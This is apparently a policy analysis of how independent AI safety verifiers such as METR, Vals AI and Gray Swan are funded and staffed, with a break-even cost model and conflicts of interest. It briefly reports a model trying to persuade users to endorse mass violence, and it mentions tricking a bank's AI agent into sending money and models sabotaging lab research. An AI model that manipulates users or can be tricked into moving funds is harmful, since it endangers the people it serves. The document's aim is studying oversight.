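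There is less evidence that businesses want a deeper check. Sachin Panicker is chief AI officer at Fulcrum Digital, which builds products on other companies' models. In Business Standard's *AGI safety paradox*, he said a business's control over AI is only as strong as its model supplier's transparency. He advised businesses to build independent oversight into their own use of AI instead of relying entirely on labs' safety claims. Following his advice would create work for firms that check a bank's chatbot, but not necessarily for firms that check the lab that made the underlying model.

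Businesses pay for outside comparisons of models. According to 8VC's *Announcing Our Investment in Vals*, they use Vals AI's measurements to choose which models to deploy and to monitor them afterwards. As an investor, 8VC wants Vals to look successful, but Vals' growth suggests the demand is real. These customers mainly want to know which model does their own work best. No large customer appears to have publicly refused a lab's products because the lab lacked an independent safety audit.

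Investors could also demand verification before a lab sells shares to the public, and Anthropic's listing tested whether they would. METR's heavily redacted report on the pace of Anthropic's progress came out while the company was preparing the sale. By 20 November, the listing was a "blockbuster", according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. Investors evidently didn't need to see the redacted evidence before they bought. Verification could still have value to them, since a full audit might have raised or lowered the share price.

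Governments can buy verification. In February 2025 Scale AI, which supplies labs with training data and also tests models, said it would be the first independent evaluator for the American government's institute, now called CAISI. Developers could have Scale test their models and then decide whether to share the results with the government. Scale argued that governments would otherwise have to build their own testing infrastructure, at great cost. Four months later Meta bought 49 per cent of Scale, so a government that relies on a private tester needs a plan in case a lab buys a stake in it.

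### Budgets and staff

| Verifier | Money | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| METR | About $71m in commitments over six months to August 2026; $13.6m in contributions in 2024 | 20 in early 2024; fewer than 50 in October 2026 |
| Vals AI | $40m from investors in August 2026, at a valuation of $400m | From 8 to about 30 during 2026 |
| Gray Swan | $40m from investors | Not reported |
| AVERI | $7.5m by its launch in January 2026, towards a goal of $13m | Budget for 14 over two years |

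CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that METR raised more than five times its 2024 contributions in half the time. This somewhat overstates METR's growth, because the new figure counts commitments, which donors may pay over several years. Still, METR's finances changed greatly within a year of its *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025), which asked donors to support all three of its main lines of work, on models' capabilities, risk assessment and monitoring.

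METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) says donations helped it recruit researchers from leading PhD programmes, give some of its best contractors permanent jobs and hire an experienced chief operating officer. METR had 20 employees when TIME visited in early 2024 and has at most 50 now.

Vals AI has grown faster, from a smaller start. Pulse 2.0's *Vals AI Raises $40 Million Series A At $400 Million Valuation* reports the company's claims that its revenue was eight times its total for 2025 and that its customer count had doubled. Vals didn't give the revenue in dollars, so it may still be small.

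The lead investor in Vals was the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which calls Vals the "independent scorekeeper" of AI in its account of the investment. 8VC points out that Vals has no model of its own to sell. But Andreessen Horowitz has also invested in OpenAI and xAI, whose models Vals might compare with their rivals. Customers who rely on the scores should know this, though the investments don't mean that the firm interferes with the scoring.

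Gray Swan, a security company that grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University, also works for labs and businesses. RegTech Analyst's *Gray Swan raises $40m to make AI deployment secure* reports that 11 recent system cards for frontier models name it as a security evaluator. Gray Swan plans to spend part of the $40m on closer relationships with labs, a sensible plan for a supplier that is awkward when the company is also a verifier.

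Smaller groups work with far less money. The charity Founders Pledge lists grants of $500,000 to a team at FAR.AI and $200,000 to Apart Research, both nonprofits that test whether models manipulate people. FAR.AI had found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, though it refused direct requests to do so. Founders Pledge says Google then built its own tests for manipulation and cut the model's compliance on such topics by more than 50 percentage points. A small grant can therefore make a visible difference, but $500,000 pays for only one or two specialists for a year.

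Labs have many more employees, though perhaps not many more who work on safety. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reported an estimate by Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, that 373 people worked full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and other public sources, so it probably missed some people. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic called the estimate too low but wouldn't supply their own figures.

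If the estimate is roughly right, the labs' safety staff do not vastly outnumber the few hundred people who assess frontier AI for outside bodies. The outside assessors are at a greater disadvantage in access, pay and computing power. Glass.ai counted 119 safety staff at Anthropic. METR has fewer than half that many employees, and it examines several other companies as well.

### A break-even case

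The figures in this example are illustrative. A verifier has 60 employees, each costing $500,000 a year in pay, benefits, office space and security. AVERI's budget implies a similar cost per employee, about $460,000. Computing costs another $10 million a year, so the verifier needs $40 million a year.

If the verifier's only clients are five labs and it audits each twice a year, it must charge $4 million an audit. Each lab then pays $8 million a year, a fifth of the verifier's revenue. A lab just above Illinois's $500 million threshold would be spending 1.6 per cent of its revenue on audits, which is a lot, but the largest labs could easily afford it.

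The verifier is in a weaker position than its clients. If one lab leaves, revenue falls to $32 million while costs stay at $40 million. To close the gap, the firm must cut the equivalent of 16 jobs, more than a quarter of its staff, or charge the other four labs $5 million an audit. Its staff would know this when deciding how to word a critical report. Under the 10 per cent limit for American rating agencies, this verifier could not audit any of its clients.

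A smaller firm with half the staff and computing could charge $2 million an audit, but each lab would still supply a fifth of its revenue. If a rival won two of the five labs, the original firm would have to charge the remaining three about $6.7 million an audit, and each would supply a third of its revenue. The market in this example has room for only about one verifier of the original firm's size, which is a problem for plans that depend on competition. Relying on one verifier also increases the risk of a shared mistake like Irregular's.

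Labs may refuse to pay $4 million per audit, since estimates for an AAL-2 audit start at $1 million. If $1 million became the usual price, ten audits would cover only a quarter of the verifier's costs.

The verifier could protect itself in three ways. If it charged $4.4 million an audit, it could set aside $4 million a year, and after two years it could survive a year without one of the labs. If donors covered half its costs, it could charge $2 million an audit, and each lab's share of its income would fall to 10 per cent. It could also sell to other businesses, but if each lab kept paying $8 million, it would need another $40 million in sales, or half its total income, to bring each lab's share down to 10 per cent.

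### Where the money could come from

| Source | Scale | Stability | Ties it creates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Tens of millions of dollars for METR; a few hundred thousand for smaller groups | Depends on the interest of a few donors | Donors' beliefs, and any shares they own in labs |
| Fees from labs | $40m a year in the example | A lab can leave after a critical report | Direct dependence on the companies under audit |
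| Pooled levy | $10m to $50m a year from each leading company, on one proposal | Good if compulsory, doubtful if voluntary | Labs may influence the fund, but don't choose the assessor |
| State contracts | A small part of METR's income | Depends on budgets and elections | The government's interest in its own AI industry |
| Sales to companies that use AI | Potentially the largest | Should grow as businesses use more AI | Commercial pressure from customers and investors, who may also have business with labs |

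Philanthropy has given METR the most freedom. METR says independent funding has been crucial to pursuing the research it considers most promising. Its donors include foundations, wealthy individuals and the UK's AISI, which is also a partner in its work. METR bans gifts from lab employees, but some of its donors work at Jane Street, a trading firm that has invested in Anthropic. METR names this group of donors on its website and the tie is remote, but it shows how hard it is to find wealthy donors with no stake in the industry.

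It is also odd for charities to pay for checks on such rich companies. METR's $71 million would fund the verifier in the example for about 21 months. In that time, the five labs would save that amount in fees and keep all the commercial benefit of a favourable report. Donors may accept this because the public also benefits, but there is no reason to expect them to do so for decades.

Koivula and Tlaie's proposed levy would move the cost to the labs. If five companies each paid the minimum of about $10 million a year, the levy would raise about $50 million annually, enough to support the verifier in the example and a smaller second team. At $50 million each, it would raise $250 million. Koivula and Tlaie say the contribution is comparable to what large American companies pay on average for financial audits, so the cost is not a strong objection.

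The design needs work, however. The proposal ties contributions to capital spending, so labs that rent much of their computing power from cloud companies could pay less than labs that own their data centres. A levy on total spending on AI computing would be harder to avoid. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum bring together the first members and provide the initial money. That might get the fund started quickly, but the Forum's members are the companies under assessment, so an independent body would have to take over before the fund chose any verifiers.

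Government contracts are still small. METR advises the European AI Office on how to assess the risk that people lose control of AI. Founders Pledge says the office lacks the capacity to enforce the safety standards it is responsible for, and that nonprofits have stepped in to help. Founders Pledge's grant to FAR.AI pays for tests intended for the office, so a charity is partly funding a government's work. This may be reasonable at first but would be a poor permanent arrangement.

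A verifier could combine these sources. In the example, $15 million from a levy, $10 million from donors, $5 million from governments and $10 million from the five labs would cover the $40 million. Each lab's direct fee would then be 5 per cent of the verifier's income, so the verifier could lose one without serious harm. The main drawback would be the time it spent satisfying four kinds of funder.

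### The market for checking ordinary uses of AI

Many more companies use AI than develop frontier models. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Miriam Vogel, chief executive of the nonprofit EqualAI, pointed out that most people encounter AI through banks, social media and other companies that didn't build the models. All those companies might pay a firm to check their systems, and a firm with hundreds of such clients could stay in business if a lab stopped hiring it.

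The best official figures come from the United Kingdom's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which estimated in November 2024 that 524 firms in the country sold AI assurance products or services. Only 84 of them specialised in AI assurance. All 524 firms together employed about 12,600 people and generated about £1 billion. The department thought the market could exceed £6.5 billion by 2035 if the government removed obstacles such as the lack of common standards.

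The department counted consulting, training and software as "assurance", along with independent checks. Much of this work involves checking whether a hiring tool discriminates or a chatbot leaks personal data. It is useful, but someone who does it well may not know how to test whether a model is hiding its intentions during training.

The big accounting firms could afford to learn to verify AI systems. Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC have combined revenue of more than $200 billion a year, and the verifier in the example would cost 0.02 per cent of that. They also know how to collect evidence, document their work and manage conflicts between clients.

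But the large accounting firms do business with AI labs. PwC agreed in 2024 to resell OpenAI's products, and Deloitte announced in 2025 that it would give about 470,000 of its people access to Anthropic's Claude. By the standard in the researchers' letter on embedded evaluators, PwC would probably have too much other business with OpenAI to assess it. Deloitte's position is less troubling because it is mainly a customer of Anthropic, but it would still be awkward for Deloitte to condemn a product its own staff uses.

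How much the wider market can support frontier work depends on the subject. The two overlap most in security. A technique that tricks a bank's AI agent into sending money to a thief may also get past the filters on a new frontier model, so Gray Swan can use the same specialists for both kinds of client. Far fewer businesses would pay for experts in biological weapons, or for someone to study whether a model might sabotage a lab's own research.

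A firm would have to subsidise that work from its other sales. Suppose it earns $100 million a year from ordinary businesses and keeps 15 per cent as profit. It could use the $15 million to employ 30 frontier specialists. Its owners might agree to this if the specialists' reputation attracted business customers, as a mention in a frontier lab's system card probably does for Gray Swan. But then a firm that lost access to the lab would also lose some of its business customers, so it would be less independent of the lab than its income from other businesses suggests.

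Investors also add pressure. If they value a company at 20 times its annual profit, a valuation of $400 million requires a profit of $20 million. A handful of labs are unlikely to pay enough to cover the cost of their audits and leave that much profit, so a company like Vals will probably concentrate on what thousands of businesses want. It may also help labs improve their models. In *Series A*, Krishnan (2026), Vals' chief executive, describes how developers make progress by defining a measurable goal, finding where a model falls short and improving it. Labs will pay for good tests to use in this way, but a favourable result gives the public less reassurance once a lab has trained its model to do well on the test.

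### What a lasting verifier would need

A verifier needs regular work, because specialists with nothing to do between releases will leave. After examining four companies in early 2026, METR concluded that assessing a whole company at intervals was much more promising than assessing each model at its launch, at least for the risk of models acting against people's intentions. Yearly or twice-yearly assessments are also much easier to plan and staff. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, and AVERI endorsed the bill, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Until then, regular work depends on labs renewing short agreements such as Apollo's.

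A verifier also has to be able to survive losing any one lab's cooperation. METR would keep its income, since it takes no fees, but it would lose free tokens and the chance to study that lab's unreleased models. Vals and Gray Swan don't appear to have published how much of their revenue comes from labs, so outsiders can't tell how they would cope. Every verifier should disclose what share of its income comes from its largest client, which would cost almost nothing.

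Keeping good staff is harder. METR's recent hiring shows that a nonprofit can recruit excellent researchers while donations are rising. Nobody yet knows whether it could keep them if donations fell and the labs offered several times their salaries. Kevin Werbach, who directs a research centre on accountable AI at the University of Pennsylvania, told CNBC in October that the network of evaluators was "not robust enough right now".

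Verifiers also have to control their costs as models improve. Krishnan says models master old benchmarks in months, so verifiers have to keep designing new ones. AI can do part of this work. METR found that agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, provided the results were easy to check. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, Newsroom America reports. Verifiers will therefore need expensive staff for some time. They can at least share tools. METR, for example, offers Hawk, free software for running evaluations on a large scale, and at least one government unit uses it.

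The condition with the weakest evidence is that a lab must lose something if it goes without verification. Freedman and Hadfield predicted in Fortune that independent verification could become a trusted signal, as financial audits did, but they were arguing for a law that would require it. Better evidence would be a hospital, pension fund or government department that required an outside safety report in its contracts and rejected a lab that didn't have one. Such buyers will first be able to compare labs' choices at the end of December, when the White House accord's deadline for hiring auditors passes.
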